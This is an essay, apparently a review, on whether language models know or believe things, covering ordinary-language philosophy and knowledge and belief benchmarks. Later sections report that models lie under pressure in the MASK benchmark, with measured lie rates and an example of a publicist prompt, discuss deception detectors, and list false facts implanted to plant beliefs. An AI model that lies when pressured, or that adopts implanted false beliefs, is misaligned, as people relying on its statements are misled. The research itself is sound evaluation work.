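Austin and Malcolm relied on their own sense of how English speakers use words. Hansen (2014), in *Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, describes a long dispute over whether they were entitled to. In 1958 Benson Mates complained that philosophers of this school couldn't agree with each other about how people use "voluntary". In 2010 Buckwalter, and separately Feltz and Zarpentine, ran experiments that failed to confirm what some philosophers had said about the everyday use of "know". A later experiment by Hansen and Chemla did support philosophers' judgements about the word. Stanley Cavell defended relying on fluent speakers because he thought that a remark about what we say is often more like stating a rule of a game than reporting a statistic.

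Henson's *Ordinary Language, Common Sense, and the Time-Lag Argument* (1967) suggests that whether a claim about ordinary usage needs research depends on the case. His main example is an argument, based on Bertrand Russell's writings, that nobody ever sees anything outside their own brain because light takes time to travel. Henson thinks it would be ridiculous to ask for research showing that "I see the cat" is ordinary English, but he allows that some of Austin's finer distinctions are less obvious.

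The pupil's case is like the cat's, since any English speaker can say that the pupil knows the date. But competent speakers who agree about the facts of the model's case still disagree about whether it "knows", so none of them can settle the question by consulting their own sense of the word. Although a survey could count the speakers on each side, a case that divides them isn't one of which they would say "that's knowing if anything is". The second premise of the argument for models is therefore not currently true. An evaluator can still propose using "know" for models that do what the pupil does, and Hansen notes that some remarks about usage may be best understood as proposals of this kind. But the evaluator would have to give reasons for the proposal, and couldn't defend it by appealing to a paradigm case.

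Even a large survey could give misleading results. Avner Baz, whose work Hansen discusses, argues that outside philosophy people ask whether someone knows something for a practical reason, such as finding out whether they can rely on her. Someone who reads "Does ChatGPT know that Paris is the capital of France?" on a questionnaire has no such reason, and may take the question to be about consciousness. Researchers might learn more by asking passengers in a hurry whether their phone's assistant knows which platform the train leaves from.

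Henson's discussion of Russell also suggests why speakers are divided. People say that they see things as they happen, and that they see cats and doors, which are some distance away. Once they learn that light takes time to travel, it can seem that they must give up one of these ways of talking. Henson says that if the conflict is real, each side is defending a feature of ordinary language. Something similar may have happened with "know". People apply it to those who can reliably answer a question and use the answer, and also to living creatures. Until recently they had little need to choose between these features.

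Henson thought the conflict over "see" was only apparent. When people say they saw a goal when it was scored, they mean that they were at the match and didn't watch it later on film, and they imply nothing about the speed of light. People draw a similar contrast between knowing a date and merely having it written down. An encyclopaedia contains the year the canal opened, but nobody would seriously say that it knows the year. A model is an artefact, like the encyclopaedia, but like the pupil it can answer a question nobody has asked in quite those words before.

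### Shanahan's caution and the case for literal talk

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, likens the bare model to an encyclopaedia. He imagines Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, gives the same answer. Alice might reasonably remark that both of them knew. Shanahan accepts this as casual talk, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he doubts that "knew" has the same sense in both cases.

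Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it. The bare model predicts which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. "Little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" too, though in that case there is no further fact to know. A complete system could in principle have beliefs, but BOT cannot check its words against anything else, whereas Bob can consult a book, ask someone or argue the point. He holds that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update its beliefs in the light of evidence.

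The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words differs from knowing facts, but not that a system trained to predict words can't also know facts, so the point about evidence is stronger. Shanahan also says that casual talk about gadgets is harmless because no one takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time. But people do ask chatbots to do better, and often get a better answer, which suggests that they take talk about chatbots more seriously than talk about watches.

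Cappelen and Dever argue that people are speaking literally when they say that a language model tells them things or answers their questions. If a woman says that her refrigerator is angry with her and a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, she takes it back at once. If she says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really tells her things, she says yes and describes the directions. They add that one verb can apply to both a person and a model, as in "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude". This sentence would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon but only figurative for Claude.

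Cappelen and Dever's conversations are invented but realistic. However, they are about telling and answering rather than knowing. A traveller would also stand by the remark that a guidebook told her how to get from Heathrow to London, yet nobody infers that the guidebook knows the way. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that a guidebook can't answer a variety of questions, but this reply relies on their linking principle rather than on what people say. If the friend had asked whether ChatGPT really *knows* the way, some speakers would have said yes, while others would have started to qualify the remark.

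The best argument for the principle is that there seems to be no other way to find out what other people know. Exams make sense only if correct answers are evidence of knowledge, and Cappelen and Dever think it is special pleading to accept this evidence from a student but refuse it from Claude without giving a reason. However, an examiner can infer a great deal from a student's few answers only because human abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can explain how the canal was financed can almost certainly find Egypt on a map. A model may have one of these abilities without the other, so the same answers support a narrower conclusion about it. This is a reason to ask a model more questions than a student, but not to disregard its answers.

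The two sides are closer than they appear. Shanahan never claimed that a system based on a language model couldn't have beliefs. When he asks whether something "really" has them, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about the thing. In a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he objects to readers who took him for a reductionist. He considers a series of increasingly sophisticated systems and holds that talk of belief needs fewer caveats further along the series.

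### The dog, the oak and the model with tools

Malcolm's writings suggest that the ability to act is especially important. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972) he described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm accepted that description. He denied only that the dog *has the thought* that the cat is up there, because he held that having thoughts in this sense requires language.

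"Knowledge of Other Minds" (1958) deals with the opposite case. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that if the rustling leaves of an oak formed sentences that told him something new, he would have evidence of a mind in the tree. Malcolm disagreed, arguing that something that makes the right sounds doesn't understand them unless it can also do things like look, point or fetch. By these standards, a silent dog is a better candidate for having beliefs than a talking tree. People also say every day that a dog knows its owner is at the door, which counts against the objection that all the clear cases of knowing are human.

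BOT resembles Price's oak, but many current models can act through tools, which are programs that let them search the web, run code or change files. Suppose an engineer asks such a model to change a setting. The model looks for the settings file in its old folder, gets an error message, searches the rest of the disk, and finds and edits the file. The engineer might say the model looked in the old folder first because it thought the file was still there. This is the same kind of explanation as the one about the dog. It makes sense of a failed action and would lead one to expect the model to look elsewhere after the error message.

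Tools also meet part of Shanahan's concern about evidence, because the model can check what it says against something outside the conversation and correct itself. In 2022, Shanahan granted that talk of belief becomes more compelling when a system consults outside sources, and that a user might say a robot knew there was a cup nearby if it offered to fetch one and then did. He still advised caution, especially if the robot could perform only a handful of simple actions in a controlled environment. That reason is much weaker now that models can work through long and varied tasks. He also pointed out that these systems haven't learned language by living among other speakers. This remains true, but people say what dogs think even though dogs haven't learned a language at all. Dogs do, however, live with the people who say this.

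Tools make it less clear whether the knower is the model or the whole system. If an assistant searches the web for the year the Suez Canal opened and reports 1869, the whole system has found out the year, much as a person does by looking it up. The search is not evidence that the model knew the year beforehand. An evaluator has to switch off the search tool to test what the model itself knows, but should leave it on to test whether people can rely on the assistant.

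## How can the ordinary use of "knows" be turned into a test?

After switching off a model's search tool, an evaluator still has to decide which use of "know" to test. In *Knowledge, the concept KNOW, and the word know*, Dudley and Vogel (2024) point out that people can know *that* something is so, or know *when*, *where* or *what* it is, but can only think *that* it is so. In recordings of parents talking with young children, "know" occurs mostly in asking and answering questions, as in "Do you know where my keys are?" and "I don't know".

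An open question such as "When did the Suez Canal open?" tests whether a model knows when. "Did the canal open in 1869?" comes closer to testing whether it knows *that* the canal opened then, but a model that agrees with everything would pass. "Do you know that the canal opened in 1869?" is no better, because it gives the answer away. "Know" is a factive verb, which means that even "She doesn't know that it opened in 1869" presupposes that it did. If the evaluator accepts "I don't know" as a reply, the test also covers the use of "know" to admit ignorance. None of these questions tests know-how, such as knowing how to pilot a ship through the canal.

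### A measure for each feature

Nobody can know a false date, so the test can start with accuracy. One right answer is weak evidence, so the evaluator writes several rewordings of the question and records how many the model gets right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires its generated rewordings to have the same truth conditions as the original question and add no new sub-questions. "When did workers finish the Suez Canal?" would break this rule as a rewording of "When did the Suez Canal open?", because a canal can be finished before it opens.

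Some models answer a question correctly but get a rewording of it wrong. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that such a model may have the fact but be unable to produce it reliably, and treats the inconsistency as a practical signal when it is hard to determine directly whether the model knows. The evaluator must then choose whether to give credit for a correct answer to any wording, to most wordings, or only to all of them.

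Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, argue that a test should let a model show what it knows through any wording of the answers. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both were trained on the same facts. The usual way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options as the examiner worded them, which rewards familiar wording. On a science test scored this way, the English model was 5.3 points ahead, but the two were level when they wrote their own answers. The paper's alternative is to reword every option, right and wrong, and score each by its most probable version.

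This leniency fits ordinary usage, since people would still say that a pupil knows the date if she wrote "eighteen sixty-nine" instead of "1869". It is harder to defend for the wording of questions. If a pupil answered 1869 when asked one way and 1859 when asked another, people would not say "she knows it if anyone does".

An evaluator can test whether a model can rule out the alternatives that matter by listing them and checking that the model prefers the right answer to each. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's degree of knowledge this way in *Inside-Out*. They pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher. To find plausible incorrect answers, they sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model.

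An average over pairs can hide the one mistake that matters. Suppose there are 50 wrong years on the list and a model ranks 1869 above all of them except 1859. It scores 98 per cent but would get the question wrong in a quiz. Gekhman and colleagues also define a stricter standard, perfect knowledge, which requires the model to rank the right answer above every wrong one. That is closer to Austin's "enough is enough", if the list contains only the alternatives that matter for the purpose. The historian with the letter to Port Said, for example, would need a list of days in November 1869.

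### Correcting for guesses

Examiners have long adjusted multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses. If each question has *k* options and a candidate gets *R* right and *W* wrong, the usual formula is:

corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*k* − 1)

Suppose the candidate knows some of the answers and guesses blindly on another *G* questions, each with *k* options. About *G*/*k* of the guesses will be right and *G*(*k* − 1)/*k* will be wrong. Dividing the number of wrong answers by *k* − 1 gives *G*/*k*, the expected number of lucky guesses. Subtracting this from the number of right answers estimates how many the candidate knew. With four options, 70 right and 30 wrong gives 70 − 30/3, or 60.

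The formula assumes that people either know an answer or choose at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". Candidates can often eliminate some of the options, and *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists this as one of the formula's weaknesses. Someone who rules out two of the four options on each of 100 questions, and then guesses, will get about 50 right and a corrected score of about 33 without knowing any of the answers. Frary, in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that candidates under this system should leave a question blank only if they can't rule out any option, so the corrected score includes partial knowledge by design.

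It also applies only to totals. An evaluator may learn that a model knows about 60 answers out of 100 without learning which 60. To judge a single fact, the evaluator has to go back to rewording the question. A blind guesser choosing among four options would get at least nine out of ten rewordings right about three times in 100,000, but only if each guess were independent. People often settle on a guess and repeat it, and a model may do the same. Rewordings are good at exposing unstable answers but can miss a lucky guess that the model repeats.

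Another approach is to penalize wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks a random guess always has a better expected score than declining to answer, whatever the model knows. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that removes this incentive. It has 6,000 questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

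When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a more recent list of results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, but scores only 46, which implies that it gets about 22 per cent wrong. Such a score combines how much a model knows with how readily it says "I don't know", so evaluators who want to measure knowledge alone should report the two separately.

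### Opportunity and use

Austin's man with the bittern had to be in a position to know that it was there. A model usually can't identify where it learned a fact, so an evaluator has to check independently whether it had the opportunity to learn it. Jackson and colleagues estimate the month in which the answer to each of their questions first became public. If a model's training text ends before that month, a right answer must be a guess or an inference, like naming the winner of an election before it happens. If the text ends later, it may include the fact, but the later date doesn't show that it does.

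Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a more direct check in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They take a fact from Wikipedia, show the model the passage that leads up to it, and ask the model to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They exclude facts that are easy to guess from the passage, so success suggests that the model retained the fact from training. They call a fact "encoded" if the model succeeds, and reserve "known" for facts that meet a more demanding standard.

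The remaining feature is range, since someone who knows a fact can use it for more than answering a direct question about it. The chapter in which the heroine sails to Bombay through the canal in 1867 would test this, but it needs two controls. A model that objects to every historical voyage would pass, so the evaluator should also submit a version set in 1871, when the journey was possible. A model might also miss the error because it is bad at checking plots, so another version should state the year the canal opened. If the model misses the error in that version too, its failure on the original is not evidence that it doesn't know the year. This test captures the use of "know" to explain what someone does, as in "she objected because she knew that the canal wasn't open yet".

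### Five definitions and a platypus

An evaluator could start from a philosopher's definition of knowledge instead of assembling these measures one at a time. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues proposed a way to test a model against each of five such definitions.

| Definition | What the model must do to know something | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of a truth, believe whatever follows from it, and believe nothing that conflicts with it | Ask about the statement, its consequences and statements that conflict with it |
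| Justified true belief | Be confident of a truth and have a justification that people can at least partly inspect | Trace the answer to training text that states it, or check the model's reasoning |
| Knowledge as basic | Have the statement in its store of known statements | None; if the store is whatever the model says, knowing is the same as saying |
| Intellectual virtue | Believe a truth purely as a result of aiming at the truth | Show that the answer comes from sources that the model can distinguish from unreliable ones |
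| Prediction | Probably believe a truth and its relevant consequences | As for true belief, but check only relevant consequences and tolerate some failures |

Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences with Llama-3-8B, a small model, and the statement that platypuses are mammals. According to the model's answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals don't lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, they concluded that under the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the justified version, because it could correctly explain why platypuses count as mammals. It also passes the prediction test, since most mammals don't lay eggs.

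The true-belief verdict is hard to accept. A biology teacher might say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as people who know about penguins say that birds fly. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what a platypus is. Taken literally, the definition is even stricter, because it requires people to believe everything that follows from what they know, and no one does. A mathematician can know the axioms and still need a proof before believing a theorem.

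The other definitions also have problems. Fierro and colleagues attribute the prediction definition to Austin, but he offered no definition, and 60 per cent of the philosophers they surveyed disagreed with the one attributed to him. The most popular definition was intellectual virtue, which 62 per cent agreed with. It is also one of the hardest to test, because an evaluator would need to establish what caused the model's answer.

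More recent work on factual knowledge mostly starts with behaviour and sets a pass mark. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if a model can answer four questions about it, two wordings in each of two directions. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model tries each question eight times and must be right in more than half of the attempts that can be marked right or wrong. Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11 or 12 per cent when they could work through the question in writing first.

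Recall depended little on a question's wording, but it did depend on its direction. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed that order. The criterion is stricter than ordinary usage in one respect, because knowing where Oasis first played is different from knowing which band first played at the Boardwalk, and a fan could easily know only one of them. Most of the models could pick out the answer to a reversed question from a list as easily as the answer to a direct one. When people can recognise a name but not recall it, they say it is on the tip of their tongue, and their friends may well say that they do know it. The criterion is lenient in another respect, because few people would say that a pupil clearly knows a date if she got it wrong three times out of eight.

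### Trying the test on people first

The biology teacher suggests that paradigm cases are better used to calibrate tests than to prove that models know things. Evaluators can try a test on clear cases of knowing and not knowing before applying it to doubtful ones. Laboratories do the same when they try a new medical test on people known to have a disease and people known not to have it. The share of clear knowers who pass is the test's *sensitivity*, and the share of clear non-knowers who fail is its *specificity*. A test is too strict if most clear knowers fail it and too lax if many lucky guessers pass.

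The evaluator must choose the people by some means other than the test itself. Those who know the canal's date could include guides at a museum of the canal and pupils who have just finished a project on it. Some should be nervous, like Woozley's student, and some should have forgotten where they learned the date. Those who don't know it should include people who have never heard of the canal, people who were told the wrong year, and people who guessed correctly. This use of paradigm cases requires less of them than Flew's argument does. Watkins objected that even the clearest examples of spies might all be innocent, but a calibration still works if a few of its cases turn out to be wrong, since one mistaken case in 200 changes the result by half a percentage point.

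Models have read so much that it is hard to find ones that clearly don't know something. For *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made up 240 questions with no supported answer, including questions about invented people and questions that leave out a necessary detail. Qwen3-8B said that it didn't know the answer to any of those in the main test. But it said the same about 36 per cent of the questions that did have answers, so its perfect record on the invented ones is evidence of little more than caution. Meng and colleagues also found that a simple program that looked only at the words and letters in the questions could nearly always rank an invented question as more suspicious than a real one. Words like "observatory" and "composer" helped it identify the invented ones. A model might therefore pass by reacting to the style of a question, without recognising that it lacks the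 answer.

In a hypothetical example of calibration, an evaluator tries three criteria on 200 people who clearly know a certain fact and 200 who clearly don't. She then applies the same criteria to a model's answers about 1,000 facts.

| Criterion | What it takes to pass | Clear knowers who pass | Clear non-knowers who fail | Facts the model "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Choosing the right option out of four, once | 200 of 200 (100%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 940 |
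| Middling | At least nine of ten open rewordings right, no switch to a named rival answer, and success in one of two tasks that depend on the fact | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 730 |
| Strict | All ten rewordings right, no switch to a rival, success in both tasks, and naming a source | 90 of 200 (45%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 315 |

The number of facts the model "knows" falls from 940 to 315 as the criterion gets stricter, even though its answers stay the same. A headline that the model knows 94 per cent of the facts, or 31.5 per cent, would mean little to a reader who didn't know which criterion the evaluator had used.

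The clear cases count against two of the criteria. The lax one passes 80 people who don't know the fact. Blind guessing would account for only 50 of them, and the rest presumably ruled out an option or two. The strict one fails more than half of the people who do know it. If the evaluator found that 80 of the 110 failed only because they couldn't name a source, she would have a good reason to drop that requirement. The middling criterion does well on both groups, but so might many others, such as one that required eight rewordings or both tasks. The clear cases don't settle which of these to use, so the evaluator has to decide whether it would be worse to pass a model that doesn't know the fact or to fail one that does. If nurses will rely on the model for drug doses, she should accept a lower sensitivity in return for a higher specificity.

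Even a good criterion can mislead when the facts are obscure. Suppose a model knows only 50 of 1,000 obscure facts. If the middling criterion has the same error rates as before, it will count about 45 of those 50 as known, along with about 48 of the 950 that the model doesn't know. More than half of the facts it counts as known will be ones the model doesn't know.

The evaluator can use the calibration to correct the model's totals as well. If *s* is the share of clear knowers who pass and *f* is the share of clear non-knowers who pass, then:

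estimated number known = (facts passed − 1,000 × *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the lax criterion this gives (940 − 400) / (1 − 0.4), which is 900. The middling criterion gives 800 and the strict one 700. If the model made the same kinds of mistake as the people in the calibration groups, the three estimates should be roughly equal. The differences suggest that its mistakes are of another kind, perhaps because naming a source is harder for it than for people. If so, the evaluator can't assume that a pass mark that works for people will also work for the model.

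## How have researchers tested whether models have beliefs, and what did they find?

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with the truth. People believe many things that are false, so a test of belief has to check instead whether what the model says, does and infers fits together and stays consistent over time. The man who thinks his neighbour is a spy counts as believing it because he tells people she is one, lowers his voice when she is in the garden, and concludes that a stranger who visits her is a spy too. If he called her a spy but gave her a key to his house, people would suspect he was joking. If he hid from her one day and gave her the key the next, having learned nothing new, it would be hard to say what he believed.

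### One number behind sixteen answers

People hold beliefs more or less firmly. A doctor who thinks that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease should answer questions, order tests and accept or refuse bets accordingly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1 could play the same role in a language model's behaviour as that probability plays in the doctor's. Their approach draws on interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, as part of a rational pattern, predicts its actions well enough.

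They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had one unknown:

- **Kidney disease:** the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** the model read the transcript of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one.
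- **Social experiments:** the model read a description of a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case: one probability, two ratings on five-step scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One of the decisions was a direct question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came from four sets of three equivalent instructions. In one set, the first instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. The second was to accept or decline a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. The third was to decide about screening on the assumption that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability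 is above 20 per cent and no when it is below.

If *z* is the hidden degree of belief, the model's chance of saying yes to decision *j* is given by:

logit P(yes) = *α*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub> × logit(*z*), where *β*<sub>j</sub> > 0

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so its logit is about −1.39. The number *α* sets how readily the model says yes, and *β* sets how sharply its answer depends on the belief. With an *α* of 4.16 and a *β* of 3, the chance of a yes is 8 per cent when *z* is 0.1, 50 per cent when *z* is 0.2, and 95 per cent when *z* is 0.4. The model behaves almost as if it had a cut-off at 20 per cent. If *β* were only 0.5 and *α* were adjusted to keep the same cut-off, the chances at 0.1 and 0.4 would be 40 and 62 per cent, and the decision would depend little on the belief.

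Because *β* must be positive, a yes must become more likely as the belief gets stronger. Without a restriction like this, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any pattern of answers. The restriction rules out a "belief" that makes a model state a higher probability of disease but also makes it less willing to bet on disease. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the outputs are independent of each other once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for everything they have in common. The stated probability fixes the scale of *z*, because its average for a given *z* must equal *z*.

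They estimated *α* and *β* from one set of cases. For each new case, they worked out *z* from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. They predicted the 13 decisions from the probability and the two ratings, and then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve brought no detectable improvement.

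In a harder version of the test, the researchers left out one type of instruction, such as the bets, or one domain when estimating the numbers, and then used those numbers to predict the decisions in the part they had left out. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the best models but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. This matters because someone who understands what another person believes can usually predict how they will act in a new kind of situation.

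For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other outputs. An evaluator can therefore largely find out how strongly one of these models believes that a patient is ill by asking it, at least in cases like these. Other experiments, however, have found gaps between stated confidence and action.

### Equivalent questions and repeated reasoning

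Weaker models often treated the equivalent instructions differently. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the matching percentage rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way, showed little of this difference. The researchers don't conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs, because those models' decisions still tended to rise with the same hidden number. Likewise, a person who thinks it will probably rain may refuse to bet on it because she hates losing money.

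Another experiment looked at how reasoning affects a model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability each time. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces, which suggests that the reasoning affected the belief. The piece of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case. Predictions were also better, sometimes much better, when all the outputs followed the same reasoning.

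Ordinary usage allows for a model to form different beliefs in different runs, since two jurors can hear the same evidence and come to believe different things. An evaluator who asks for a probability in one run and a decision in another may therefore be comparing two different beliefs. If so, a mismatch between the probability and the decision wouldn't show that the model had failed to act on what it believed. This possibility also raises the question of whether the believer is the model or the single conversation.

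The experiment captures the connection between what a model says and what it chooses better than any other test described here, and it allows for false beliefs. It leaves out how a belief stands up to objections and, because all 16 outputs concern the same unknown, most of what people infer from their beliefs. The choices are also only written answers, which don't affect any patient's care. A programmer could easily make a hospital's risk calculator do well on the kidney cases by having it print a probability and apply the matching cut-offs, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The calculator couldn't read a game of Werewolf, so the variety of the cases is some evidence of belief, in addition to the scores.

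### Choices and the reasons given for them

People expect a believer to be able to say why they believe something, and they expect that reason to be connected to what the believer does. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave for their choices with the reasons that best explained those choices. Each problem offered two options with four features, each rated low, medium or high. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to the treatment. Neither option was better on every feature. The model chose one and named the feature that mattered most.

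Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each feature. Suppose a model choosing between two drugs gives weights of 1.5 to efficacy, 1 to safety and 0.5 to durability. Drug A is one step better on efficacy and one step better on safety, drug B is two steps better on durability, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A, safety adds 1, and durability subtracts 1. The total of 1.5 gives the model about an 82 per cent chance of choosing A, and efficacy contributes most. If the model picks A but its explanation gives safety as the main reason, the explanation doesn't match the estimated contributions.

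Across four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, the weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. Weighting all the features equally was less accurate, so the models did have priorities of their own. The feature a model named was the one with the largest contribution only 61 per cent of the time. But when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never named border thickness, so they weren't naming features at random.

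The stated reason differed from the estimated one in 42 per cent of cases where two features contributed almost equally, but in only 11 per cent of cases where one feature contributed much more than the others. Because the estimated weights could also be wrong, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed the information about one feature at a time. Removing the feature with the largest estimated contribution changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent for the feature the model had named. The estimate was therefore usually a better guide to what had driven the choice, though the stated reason was often relevant too.

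Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a "weak, decision-local" form of belief, which falls short of the stricter standards that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed. "Superficial" in their title refers to the view that belief is a stable pattern of outward behaviour. People often misjudge why they chose something and still have beliefs about it, so a poor account of one's reasons isn't strong evidence against having a belief.

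A more serious difficulty is that the study measures priorities, which are not obviously beliefs. A choice depends on what someone wants as well as what they believe. Two doctors can agree about every property of two drugs and still prescribe different ones because one cares more about side effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate beliefs from preferences by testing whether a model's bad moves in a simple grid world come from false beliefs, unsuitable preferences or a failure to act on its beliefs or preferences.

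### Saying something without believing it

People sometimes say what they don't believe, so a test can't treat whatever a model says as its belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The MASK Benchmark* because they wanted to measure lying. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is intended to make someone accept it. A model that gets a fact wrong isn't lying if it believes what it says, so they had to establish what the model believed separately from what it said.

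Scale Labs' *MASK*, a web page that explains the procedure and ranks newer models, gives the example of whether living woolly mammoths can be found in San Diego Zoo. An evaluator proceeds in four steps:

1. Ask the model the question three times, with nothing in the prompt that encourages a lie.
2. If the three answers agree, ask two related questions whose answers should fit with them.
3. If everything fits, record the answer as the model's belief. Otherwise record that it has no belief on the matter.
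4. Compare the belief with what the model says under pressure, for instance when a prompt makes it the zoo's publicist and a visitor asks about the mammoths.

For questions about numbers, Ren and colleagues use only the repeated direct question. Another language model reads all the answers and works out what each one asserts. On a set of 150 examples, the final verdicts matched human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

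The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. Newer models lie far less, and the best on Scale Labs' leaderboard do so only about 4 per cent of the time. But the other 96 per cent includes evasive replies and cases in which the model has no belief, which together make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model whose answers to the neutral questions kept changing would rarely count as lying, so a low rate of lying can reflect unstable beliefs as well as honesty.

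As a check, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had classed as honest or as lies. They also found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to the belief questions, which makes it easier to say what those models believe.

MASK captures the ordinary distinction between lying and being mistaken, and it requires more than one answer before attributing a belief to a model. It leaves out action almost entirely. Ren and colleagues explain that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital, but their procedure tests only answers to questions. In 27 per cent of the leaderboard's examples, the evaluators assume without testing that the model believes facts the prompt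 gives it in confidence.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question this assumption. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The denial may therefore have been part of a performance, like an actor's line on stage, rather than a lie. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users.

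Smith and colleagues also doubt that a belief measured in one conversation must persist in the next. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the characters in MASK. They think the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini believed the false statement "I am Qwen," and an evaluator who compared that statement with an answer from another conversation would wrongly call it a lie. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid both problems by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but it is hard to be sure they succeeded.

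*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses MASK to test a coding model but replaces "lie" with the more cautious "inconsistent with knowledge". This avoids any claim about the model's intentions, but "belief" would be a better word than "knowledge" for what MASK establishes. If a model always says, even under pressure, that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, its false answer would count as consistent with its knowledge.

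### Implanting a false belief

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving a model a belief themselves. They then know what it is supposed to believe, and if the belief is false and unusual, the model is unlikely to act on it for some other reason. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, which they sorted by how plausible they were:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
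|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| An obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

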